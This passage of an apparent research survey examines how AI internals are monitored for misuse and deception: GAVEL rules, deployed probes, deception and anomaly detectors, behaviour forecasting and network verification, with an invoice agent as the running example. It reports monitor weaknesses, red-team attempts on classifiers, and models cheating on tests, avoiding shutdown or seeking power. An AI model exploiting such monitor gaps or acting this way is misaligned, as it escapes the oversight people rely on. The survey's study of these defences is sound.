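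The detector is a small recurrent network that reads these activations five tokens at a time and gives each element a probability. Its training examples contain one element each, so a contributor can add a new element without writing examples of every combination. The detector still recognised combinations, with several elements active on some tokens in 54% of the malicious conversations it caught.

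GAVEL counts an element as present if its probability has passed a threshold anywhere in a window, which is usually the whole conversation. The rules then combine the elements:

| Misuse | The rule fires if the model has |
|---|---|
| Phishing | created content AND (told the user to click OR told the user to provide something OR dealt with personal information) |
| Tax scam | made a threat AND dealt with taxation |
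| Shopping scam | dealt with personal information AND dealt with payment tools AND given any of seven instructions |
| Election propaganda | created content AND dealt with electoral politics |

The window discards the order of events. This hardly matters for a tax scam, but the invoice rule depends on that order, so it can't be used. The invoice rule also needs "not", which the rule language includes but none of the nine rules in the study uses.

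GAVEL can also score a rule from 0 to 1 by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of its required elements. One element with a low probability lowers this score more than it would lower an ordinary average. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 0.43, whereas the average is 0.63. The owner of the invoice agent could return *undecided* for middling scores, although Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether a rule fires.

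### GAVEL's results

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse. Four are in the table, and the other five are romance scams, malicious database queries, encouragement of delusions, racist content and anti-LGBTQ content. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations containing the misuse and 500 harmless conversations on closely related topics. The researchers used 50 of the misuse conversations to set the thresholds.

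On Mistral-7B, GAVEL detected 86% to 100% of misuse, depending on the kind. The table compares its average results with those of some alternatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse detected and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% |
| Activation classifier trained on whole kinds of misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
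| Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation model | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| RepBending, which trains a model to refuse | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 0.69 | under 1% |

Some of these comparisons favour GAVEL. Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote its rules for these nine kinds of misuse, while the moderation tools follow their own developers' policies. They also counted RepBending's refusals as detections, because RepBending is not a detector. The fairest comparison is with the activation classifier, which also learned from examples of these nine kinds. The classifier's main weakness was false alarms, which reached 35% for phishing. A classifier trained on whole phishing conversations can learn the topic instead of the offence, and breaking the offence into elements seems to help.

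GAVEL raised false alarms more often in other tests. The rate was 8.8% on UltraChat and 0.8% on DialogueSum, two collections of ordinary conversations. In the same paper's comparison of activation types, even the better type gave false alarm rates of 14% for shopping scams and 9% for racism. The low average in the table is therefore a poor guide to how often an owner would see false alarms.

When GPT-4 was given the definitions behind the rules, it judged undisguised conversations from their text about as well as GAVEL did from the model's internals. Reading the internals is most useful when a model hides its purpose. In a test where a model worked promotion of its own products into medical advice, GAVEL detected 73% of cases and GPT-4 detected 24%.

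Rozenfeld and colleagues also used a detector trained only on English to look for four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin. It found between 86% and 98% of the cases, with a false alarm rate of at most 2%. They report that the same texts and rules also worked for Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, although smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier readings. GAVEL added about 0.6% to Mistral-7B's time per token.

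### Can organisations share rule sets?

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that organisations could exchange rules for AI models as they already do for computer networks. The rules and training texts are easy to share because they are only text. Their software can also write new ones from a description of the misuse. On outside datasets, the rules it wrote detected 76% of phishing cases and 91% to 98% of cases in three other groups, but the paper gives no false-alarm rates for these tests.

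The comparison with cybersecurity is imperfect because a rule that looks for a certain string in network traffic matches the same string everywhere, while a GAVEL rule depends on a detector that each organisation trains on its own model, with its own thresholds. Two companies could install an identical rule and get very different error rates. Besides the rule, they would need to share a set of labelled test conversations and agree on the highest error rates they will accept.

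A shared rule also enforces its author's policy. The election rule fires whenever a model creates content about electoral politics, so it would block a neutral guide to polling stations. A company that wanted such guides would have to notice this and rewrite the rule.

GAVEL doesn't run its rules over a fully shared format, because each model needs its own detector. Con-spec comes closer. Mangal and colleagues used CLIP's space to check rules of the same form on ResNet18 and on CLIP itself, but these are only two image models, and one of them supplied the format. The shared probes on the Universal Activation Bus read several language models, but no logical rule combines their results. Applying GAVEL's formulas to the results of such probes seems feasible and would be an obvious next experiment.

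### Probes in deployed systems

AI developers already use simpler checks on activations in their products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect prompts asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model that checks each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the researchers had to design new kinds.

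They also combined a probe with a language model by setting two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- score of τ₁ or less: treat the prompt as harmless;
- score between τ₁ and τ₂: ask the language model;
- score of τ₂ or more: treat the prompt as an attack.

This works like a permission rule with three verdicts, plus a procedure for settling the undecided cases. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower average error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The average is weighted to count false alarms most heavily. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

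*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, which Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system uses less than a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design, in which a language model checked every exchange. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

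A flag rate includes both real misuse and false alarms, but not misuse the system missed. To look for misses, Cunningham and colleagues had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system. Nobody found a single approach that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Readings can become less reliable when a model's training or inputs work against them, so an error rate measured under ordinary conditions may be too low.

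These deployed systems look for one broad kind of misuse. The invoice rule would need several specific readings at once, and the errors in those readings would add up.

### Several readings at once

Suppose the rule needs to know whether the agent is about to edit bank details, whether the owner has confirmed an edit, and whether the confirmation is for the same account. If each reading is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in

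0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

or 86% of cases. With ten such readings, the figure is only 60%. For three readings to be right together 95% of the time, each must be about 98.3% accurate.

A wrong reading does not always change the verdict. Suppose a rule fires only when three elements are all present, and each element is read correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The rule misses 14% of real cases, because one wrong reading is enough to stop it from firing. If none of the elements is present, a false alarm requires three errors at once, which happens in about 1 in 8,000 cases. If two are present, as in a harmless conversation on a related topic, the false-alarm rate is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.5%. Requiring more elements therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses.

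The three readings' errors may not be independent, because all the readings come from the same activations. If the readings always failed in the same 5% of cases, they would all be right in the other 95%. Only a test of the whole rule can measure its error rate.

Long conversations cause a further problem when a rule counts an element as present after a single detection. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "the owner has confirmed this edit" in one segment out of 10,000. A 5,000-token thread has 1,000 five-token segments, so the chance of at least one false confirmation is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. A false detection can only cause a false alarm under GAVEL's rules, but it would permit the payment under the invoice rule.

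### When forbidden cases are rare

Even a very accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose the agent is about to make a forbidden edit in one invoice out of 10,000. The rule detects 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Out of a million invoices:

| | Number of invoices | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden edit | 100 | 99 |
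| No forbidden edit | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The owner gets about 100 false alarms for each true one. A person who has to check them all will probably start to approve them without looking. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be true.

Tests of ordinary size can't establish such a low rate. Even if GAVEL had raised no false alarms in 500 harmless conversations, the rule of three would only show that the rate is probably below 0.6%. If one exchange in 10,000 were forbidden, a rate of 0.6% could mean about 60 false alarms for each true one. Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% is much lower and would mean 500 flags per million exchanges, but at least four out of five of those flags would be false.

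A second check that has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently reduces the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and keeps 98 of the 99 true ones. It therefore matters that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, probes and separate classifiers seem to pick up different signals.

The owner can also apply the rule to fewer invoices. If only 1% of invoices ask for new bank details, and every forbidden edit is among them, then one in 100 of those invoices leads to a forbidden edit. The same rule now gives one false alarm for each true alarm. The owner can select these invoices without reading the agent's internals, because the accounts system can run the rule whenever the agent tries to save new bank details.

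## Do internal readings predict behaviour in situations not yet tried?

GAVEL and the probes in Google's and Anthropic's systems detect a request that the model has already received or behaviour that has already begun, but the owner of the invoice agent wants to predict what it will do. In a fair test, two forecasters would predict, for each of 200 new invoices, whether the agent will ask before it changes bank details, and write down their predictions before anyone knows what it does. Both would have the full record of the agent's past behaviour, but only one would also have readings of its internals. If the readings don't make the predictions more accurate, they have no value for prediction, even if they describe the agent well.

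Sharkey and colleagues call accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without an understanding of a model's internals. Their most ambitious hope is to show that something is absent from a model. If researchers could identify every component of a model and none had anything to do with bioweapons, they could predict that the model would probably be unable to explain how to make one. The invoice agent needs the ability to edit bank details for the edits its owner has confirmed, so that argument doesn't help the owner, who needs to know when the agent will use this ability.

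Prediction is also a good way to choose between explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of gender errors in machine translation. The model might respond to gender directly, or it might use profession as a stand-in. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so the only way to tell which is right is to test their differing predictions on new kinds of text.

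### Models that pass the same tests and then differ

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up a case in which past behaviour is almost useless for forecasting. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, like `(())`, and every false one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `((`. A model could therefore get every label right by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. The two rules give different labels only to strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, such as `)(`, and the training data contained none of these.

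Every model labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. A few one-layer models labelled these strings by the first bracket alone, although they did not do this on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues then used only familiar strings to examine the models' attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Some heads reliably separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, about a third of the models that followed the nesting rule had no such head.

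The researchers also made forecasts for models they had left out of the fitting. The table gives the AUROC for identifying the models that follow the nesting rule.

| Basis of the forecast | Training settings already tested | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and other training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

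Training settings therefore predicted behaviour better than the models' internals did, as long as researchers had already tested models with the same settings. When the settings were new, they predicted behaviour hardly better than guessing, while the internals were still somewhat informative. A vendor's next agent will probably have new settings. But an AUROC of 0.75 means ranking one pair of models in four in the wrong order.

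The heads did not necessarily cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, but models with another type followed it more. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24. So if an evaluator disables part of the invoice agent and finds no change on ordinary invoices, they have learned little about what that part does on strange ones.

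The result also held in a task closer to ordinary language, turning statements into questions. Li and colleagues used an attention pattern in 79 models to forecast which grammatical rule each would apply to new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. But to forecast the bracket models' behaviour from general attention statistics, they needed 150 similar models whose behaviour on the new strings they already knew, and the owner has no such collection of invoice agents.

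### When a familiar mechanism stops working

A forecast can also be about how a single model behaves when its inputs change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the parts of a model that carry out a task can be used to detect when its answers have become unreliable.

In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to determine whether a price lies within a given range. Earlier research had found the activations that carry the results of the two comparisons involved. The researchers' main method, counterfactual simulation, copies these activations from a new question into runs on familiar questions that the model has answered correctly. If the familiar runs then give the answers that the known algorithm predicts, the mechanism is probably still working, and the method predicts that the model will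 answer the new question correctly.

Changing the currency format, for example from dollars to lira, lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The table shows how well three methods separated right answers from wrong ones, again measured by AUROC.

| Method | Familiar format | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
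| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar questions, but it had evidently learned something that correlated with correct answers only in that format. The performance of counterfactual simulation fell much less. Huang and colleagues tried ten such changes across five tasks, and counterfactual simulation did better than the other methods on eight of them.

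Differences in study design may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that heads can predict a rule while working against it. Li and colleagues compared many models, so any trace that correlates with a rule could help predict it. Huang and colleagues followed one model as its inputs changed, and a trace that plays no part in producing the answer is more likely to stop correlating with it under those changes.

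Counterfactual simulation requires a known algorithm, which nobody has for the invoice agent, and a run of the model on the new input. It also predicts only whether an answer is correct, not what the answer will be. It still suggests a good use for the verdict *undecided*: if the agent's usual check for a confirmation stops working on a scanned letter, the rule should return that verdict and send the letter to a person.

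### What activations add to a transcript

For large language models, the obvious alternative to an internal reading is a careful reading of the text. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a language model serving as the forecaster reads a transcript and a claim about what would have happened if the input had been different. For the invoice agent, the claim might be that it would have asked for confirmation if the note had come as a scanned letter. Some forecasters can also use activation tools, such as activation oracles, up to five times. They may read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they are supposed to predict.

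*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tools did not improve the forecasts. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the result more narrowly, as no gain over the model's written reasoning. It also reports that more accurate reconstructions of activations did not necessarily reproduce behaviour better, which is another reason not to judge a shared format by explained variance alone.

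Oldfield and colleagues tested four models with written reasoning turned off. The models read stories from online forums and judged whether the narrator was in the wrong, while the user hinted at a preferred answer. A monitor then had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor was the same model with a small set of extra weights that were switched on only after the conversation, so it could read the earlier activations but not alter them.

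For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of monitor on altered versions of each conversation. One version put the same text into a single message, so its activations contained the same information but were not the ones that had produced the answer. Monitors trained on the original activations reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Across this task and a second one about accepting changes to code, they beat monitors trained on the best altered version by at most 0.014. Even a single number, the gap between the model's probabilities for its two possible answers, scored 0.92 to 0.96.

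The original activations were often more useful in borderline cases, where rewording a story changed the answer the model gave when it had no hint. The probability gap was much less reliable in these cases, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than in the others. This matters for the invoice agent because its owner needs a forecast more when the agent's choice is unclear.

In a further experiment, one of the models answered without any hint, and the monitor had to predict whether a particular hint would have changed the answer. Access to the original activations helped here too, so they can be useful even when the model has not processed the hint.

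*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a larger advantage for a different kind of reader, the model itself. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a separate role, called the observer. Some training questions asked what the model would do next, and the researchers checked the answers against responses the observer had not seen. The observer shares the model's weights and can use everything the model computed during the conversation.

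The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907 on five kinds of behaviour left out of its training, including cheating on coding tests. An outside model that read only the transcript scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796. When the observer reasoned in writing before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside monitor that also reasoned. The results show that a model's own weights can help to interpret what it has done, but they are weaker evidence about forecasting because the tests mostly concerned behaviour already in the transcript.

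*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) used linear probes to forecast what a model would do later in the same response. The probes estimated the chance of a given behaviour from the model's activations partway through its reasoning. Yes-or-no versions of these forecasts were right more than 70% of the time in 20 of 24 settings, and 91% of the time for refusals. The probes did better than random guessing and than predicting from each behaviour's average rate, but a person or a model reading the same unfinished reasoning might have done equally well.

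*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses forecasting models to make predictions even earlier, before a language model produces the first token of its answer. They predict the activations the model will have while answering. These predicted activations still contain information about behaviour, and the method also works on prompts from new domains. An evaluator could in principle put a predicted activation through an adapter and apply the permission rule before the agent has written anything. But the experiments cover only one layer in each of two models, and the behaviour labels came from another language model and were not checked extensively against human judgements.

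### Probes on new kinds of deception

An agent that hides an unconfirmed edit from its owner would be especially dangerous, and researchers have trained many probes to detect deception. They can easily tell a model to lie and record its activations, but the owner needs a probe that works on an agent nobody has told to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on instructed deception and tested them on scenarios such as insider trading, where a model deceived without being told to. The newer study tests transfer in both directions between instructed and spontaneous deception. It also finds that the activations that reveal deception do not always control it.

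*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that deception is too varied for a single probe. The best general probe improved the average AUROC by 0.032. Using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but those probes were chosen after the results were known. Experiments with artificial data suggest that developers could get the same benefit in advance if they knew which type to expect, but they often don't know this for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

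The same study found that the pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. Two vendors could therefore train deception probes on the same agent and get very different warnings because they worded their instructions differently. A shared format would not fix this, but a shared probe would at least give both vendors the same definition of deception.

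Training data also mattered most in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny facts. Someone who says false things in character is not necessarily lying, so a probe that only detects false statements will raise false alarms. Many so-called deception probes had in effect learned to detect lies, so they can also miss deception that uses true statements. For example, the invoice agent could mislead the owner by saying "I have updated the supplier's record" without mentioning that nobody confirmed the change.

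*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes on different mixtures of fabrication, exaggeration and omission. When the researchers removed the directions in activation space that a linear probe would use, some of the deception signal remained. Deception therefore seems to be spread over several directions, and a rule based on only one could miss a new type of deception.

Hallucinations are false statements that models make without any apparent intention to deceive. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate methods for detecting them performed almost at random outside their training data, even between question-answering tasks with a similar structure.

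Probes can work on new material. GAVEL's detector, for example, worked in two languages that were absent from its training. But to test a probe for the invoice agent, the owner should leave a whole type of fraud out of the training data and check whether the probe still detects it. Holding back random examples of a familiar fraud is not enough.

### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

The clearest example of forecasting an update's effects before the vendor trains it comes from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. They used the vectors to predict how fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) would shift the model's character.

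A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that stands for a character trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in plain language. It produces one group of responses that show the trait and another that do not, and takes the difference between their average activations:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

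To see how this can become a forecast, suppose the invoice agent's vendor plans to fine-tune it on examples of prompt, obliging customer service. An evaluator could build a vector v for "gives in to pressure" and measure how far each planned training answer lies along it:

score(h) = h · v / ‖v‖

If the training answers average 3.0 and the current agent's own answers to the same messages average 1.2, the evaluator would expect the new data to push the agent towards the trait. The evaluator can make this forecast before training, using only the current model and the planned data. But the forecast covers only a broad tendency, and an agent can become slightly more obliging without ever making an unconfirmed edit.

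*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests whether unwanted behaviour can be forecast before fine-tuning. In one task with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted that the behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. Searching the training data for keywords or related meanings gave no warning. The forecast was therefore useful as a warning, but it was too low to be a useful estimate of the rate.

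Forecasting was also faster than fine-tuning, taking 449 seconds rather than 2,519 for the same task on Qwen3-14B. But 2,519 seconds is only 42 minutes, short enough that a developer with a small update could train the model and test it instead. Forecasts would be more valuable for long training runs, but these experiments do not show whether they work there.

There is some reason to expect similar forecasts to work for several models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studied how training a model on one value affects its behaviour on others. Similarities between activations predicted these effects much better than similarities between written descriptions of the values, which had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. For each combination of model and training method, a 66-by-66 table recorded the similarities between persona vectors, and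 these tables were highly correlated with one another. Models from two vendors may therefore have similar relationships between traits, even if their vectors have different coordinates.

Fine-tuning is probably the easiest kind of change to forecast. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that it mostly strengthens circuits the model already has. A model trained from scratch has no earlier activations to base a forecast on, and none of these studies made one for such a model.

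### Planted faults and unusual reasons

Researchers can also test internal readings by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators to find it. The best-documented example so far is Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden motive, in which a natural language autoencoder helped but most attempts still failed. Such an audit can identify a motive, but researchers still have to work out what the model would do because of it.

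Mechanistic anomaly detection compares a model's internals in a new case with its internals in cases that people trust, and flags the new case if they differ too much. Auditors usually have some idea of what to look for, but this method doesn't require one, or a list of forbidden acts. For the invoice agent, the trusted cases could be payments that the owner has checked by hand. The detector should give a warning if the agent approves a payment for an unusual reason, even when the approval looks normal.

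A common way to measure the difference is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average trusted activation and Σ records how trusted activations vary together, the distance d of a new activation h is given by

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This compares each deviation with the usual variation in that direction. If trusted activations typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a deviation of 10 in the first is ordinary, while a deviation of 5 in the second is five times the usual amount.

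Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many other measures on two models with planted faults. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. Detectors based on these measures learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group. They were then given harder questions with new names and had to flag the ones with names from Bob's group.

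The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, the averages on every task except arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. The researchers conclude that no detector works for all models and tasks.

Both figures come from detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test cases, including some in which the model was using the faulty rule. The owner wants to detect such a case the first time it happens, when there are no earlier examples to learn from. Detectors that learned only from trusted cases did somewhat worse on average.

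The best detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.926 even on cases where the faulty rule gave the right answer by luck. A test of the answers alone would have found nothing wrong in these cases. If this worked for the invoice agent, it could detect when the agent asks for confirmation for a bad reason and might stop asking when circumstances change.

But an unusual computation can be harmless. A detector may rate an honest invoice in Finnish as more unusual than a skilful forgery in English. Detectors did better on most tasks in the original version of the experiment, which used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because they could detect the name instead of the faulty reasoning. An alarm should therefore lead to the verdict *undecided* rather than *forbidden*.

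A more basic difficulty, according to Sharkey and colleagues, is that researchers need a reliable way to divide a network into mechanisms before they can detect an unusual one. Sparse autoencoders only show which features are active, but a network could process two payments using the same features combined in different ways.

### How far behaviour alone can go

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures without interpreting any internals, so their method is the baseline that internal readings should have to beat. To get a line that they can extend beyond the test set, they convert each query's probability p of causing the unwanted behaviour to a score:

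ψ = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest queries, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.

Suppose the owner tests many notes that request new bank details. The riskiest note in 100 has a 0.01% chance of causing an unconfirmed edit, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is this chance, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it keeps falling by a quarter for each tenfold increase in the number of notes, the chance is about 0.6% for the riskiest note in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. The owner learns that a serious failure is likely at scale, even though the agent may never have failed in a test.

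This forecast requires accurate values for very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated them from the probabilities a model gives to particular words, because measuring a 0.01% chance by repeated sampling would take tens of thousands of runs for each note. Estimating such probabilities from a model's weights is a separate line of research.

The researchers also forecast whether models would choose options that gave them more power, kept them from being shut down, or copied their weights elsewhere. They used multiple-choice questions and varied the instructions that told the model what job it was doing. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. When no instruction in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18.

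In the experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast of the riskiest query was too low 34% of the time, so it usually erred on the side of caution. But Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when real queries differ in kind from the test queries. If fraudsters invent a new trick, the line fitted to old tricks may no longer apply. Internal readings could be most useful in such cases, but none of the experiments here compared them with this forecasting method or combined the two.

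### Which forecasts are still missing

Almost all tests of internal readings use new inputs that a researcher could run the model on. The readings were most useful when models behaved identically on familiar inputs, or when researchers already knew the mechanism. In most forecasting tests on large models where a full transcript was available, the reported gain was small or zero. The owner also has the least need of a forecast in these cases, because a simulated run would often answer the question.

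Jones and colleagues provide the only tested forecast here for inputs too rare to turn up in sampling, and it uses behaviour alone. A probe or an anomaly detector could flag such an input once it arrived, but could not predict how often to expect one. For models that do not exist yet, there are forecasts of the effects of fine-tuning, but no comparison with the most obvious baseline, the assumption that the next version will behave like the last one.

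None of these forecasts used a shared dictionary, the Universal Activation Bus or another format that translates activations between models. Li and colleagues came closest by summarising the attention of every bracket model in the same 15 numbers and using one classifier for models with different numbers of layers and heads. However, all the models had the same basic design and did the same task. The pooled probes by Kim and colleagues worked on a model left out of their training, but they classified texts rather than forecasting actions.

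The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that steering interventions may not transfer between models either. The observer experiments raise a similar concern about forecasts. When the observer's developers trained two other models on the same questions and answers about Qwen, those models scored 0.684 and 0.647, far below Qwen's own observer. They had only the transcript, so the result does not show that translated activations would have failed. They also scored lower than the outside monitor, which had not received this training, so the choice of models may explain part of the gap. But much of the observer's advantage may come from having the same weights as the model it describes. If so, a shared format would have to carry that advantage over to a reader with different weights, and nobody has yet tested whether it can.

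## Can a verdict cover every input?

A monitor checks one input at a time, and a forecast covers inputs similar to those already sampled. A mathematical proof can also cover inputs that nobody has written down. Ideally, the owner of the invoice agent would have a proof that no email can lead to an unconfirmed edit. Researchers can already prove statements of this form about some neural networks, but those networks are far smaller than the ones behind today's agents, and the statements are much narrower.

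### How a proof covers a whole region

Take a network f, a set X of inputs and a property ψ that the output should have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define verification as deciding whether

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

A test checks a single input x. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X whose output breaks the property, and proves the property by showing that none exists.

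The simplest method follows intervals through the network. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can be anything between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

We want to prove that y never exceeds 2.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 3, which is true but too loose to prove the property.

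In fact y never exceeds 2. The interval method allows for h₁ and h₂ reaching their upper limits together. This can't happen, because h₁ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then h₂ is 0. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer.

A widely used method called CROWN writes each bound as a formula in the original inputs, which keeps track of how the units depend on each other. Here h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, since that sum is never negative. For h₂, CROWN replaces the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) ≤ (t + 1)/2, so

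y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5

This is closer to 2.2 but still too high. The verifier can now split the problem into two cases. When h₂ is active, meaning above zero, y = 2x₁, and when it is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases y cannot exceed 2, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Interval bounds and CROWN never prove a false property, but they are incomplete methods, so they return *unknown* when their bounds are too loose. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has an answer, and each unit that might be active or inactive can double the number of cases. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) explains that n ReLU units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Thirty units can allow more than a billion combinations, and real networks can have tens of thousands of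 units. Good verifiers settle many combinations with a single bound, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially.

### The largest networks verified so far

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the largest network in the latest round of this annual competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds with splitting, proved all 18 properties of this network. Each property concerned small changes to one picture, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

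VGGNet16 is about a fiftieth of the size of the language models in the GAVEL experiments, and it has a simpler design. The competition's benchmark for transformers uses two image classifiers with about 70,000 weights each. Its designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Verifiers must determine whether the classification stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255, one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. Another benchmark, whose networks have up to 68 million weights, includes vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 problems. But those networks have only five inputs, so there is much less to search.

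The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to the invoice agent's problem. It takes sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, rewords each one in several ways, and uses a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. It then draws the smallest box around the lists for each sentence. The property to prove is that a small classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 662.

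These boxes have the same limits as the ones in the Con-spec experiments. A new rewording may fall outside its box, and a counterexample may not match any real sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that places sentences in the space. A verified permission rule on top of an unverified encoder would have both weaknesses.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network can behave differently from its idealised version when an input is very close to the limit. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers that the organisers could detect. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using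 the model Opus 4.8. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check, so that it would matter less who or what wrote the tool.

Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over two graphics processors, which roughly halved the peak memory on each. This version of their method had to use plain intervals in parts of the network. The bounds were practically unchanged for a network with one such part, but they were off by more than 700 for a network with three.

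### Activation patterns as specifications

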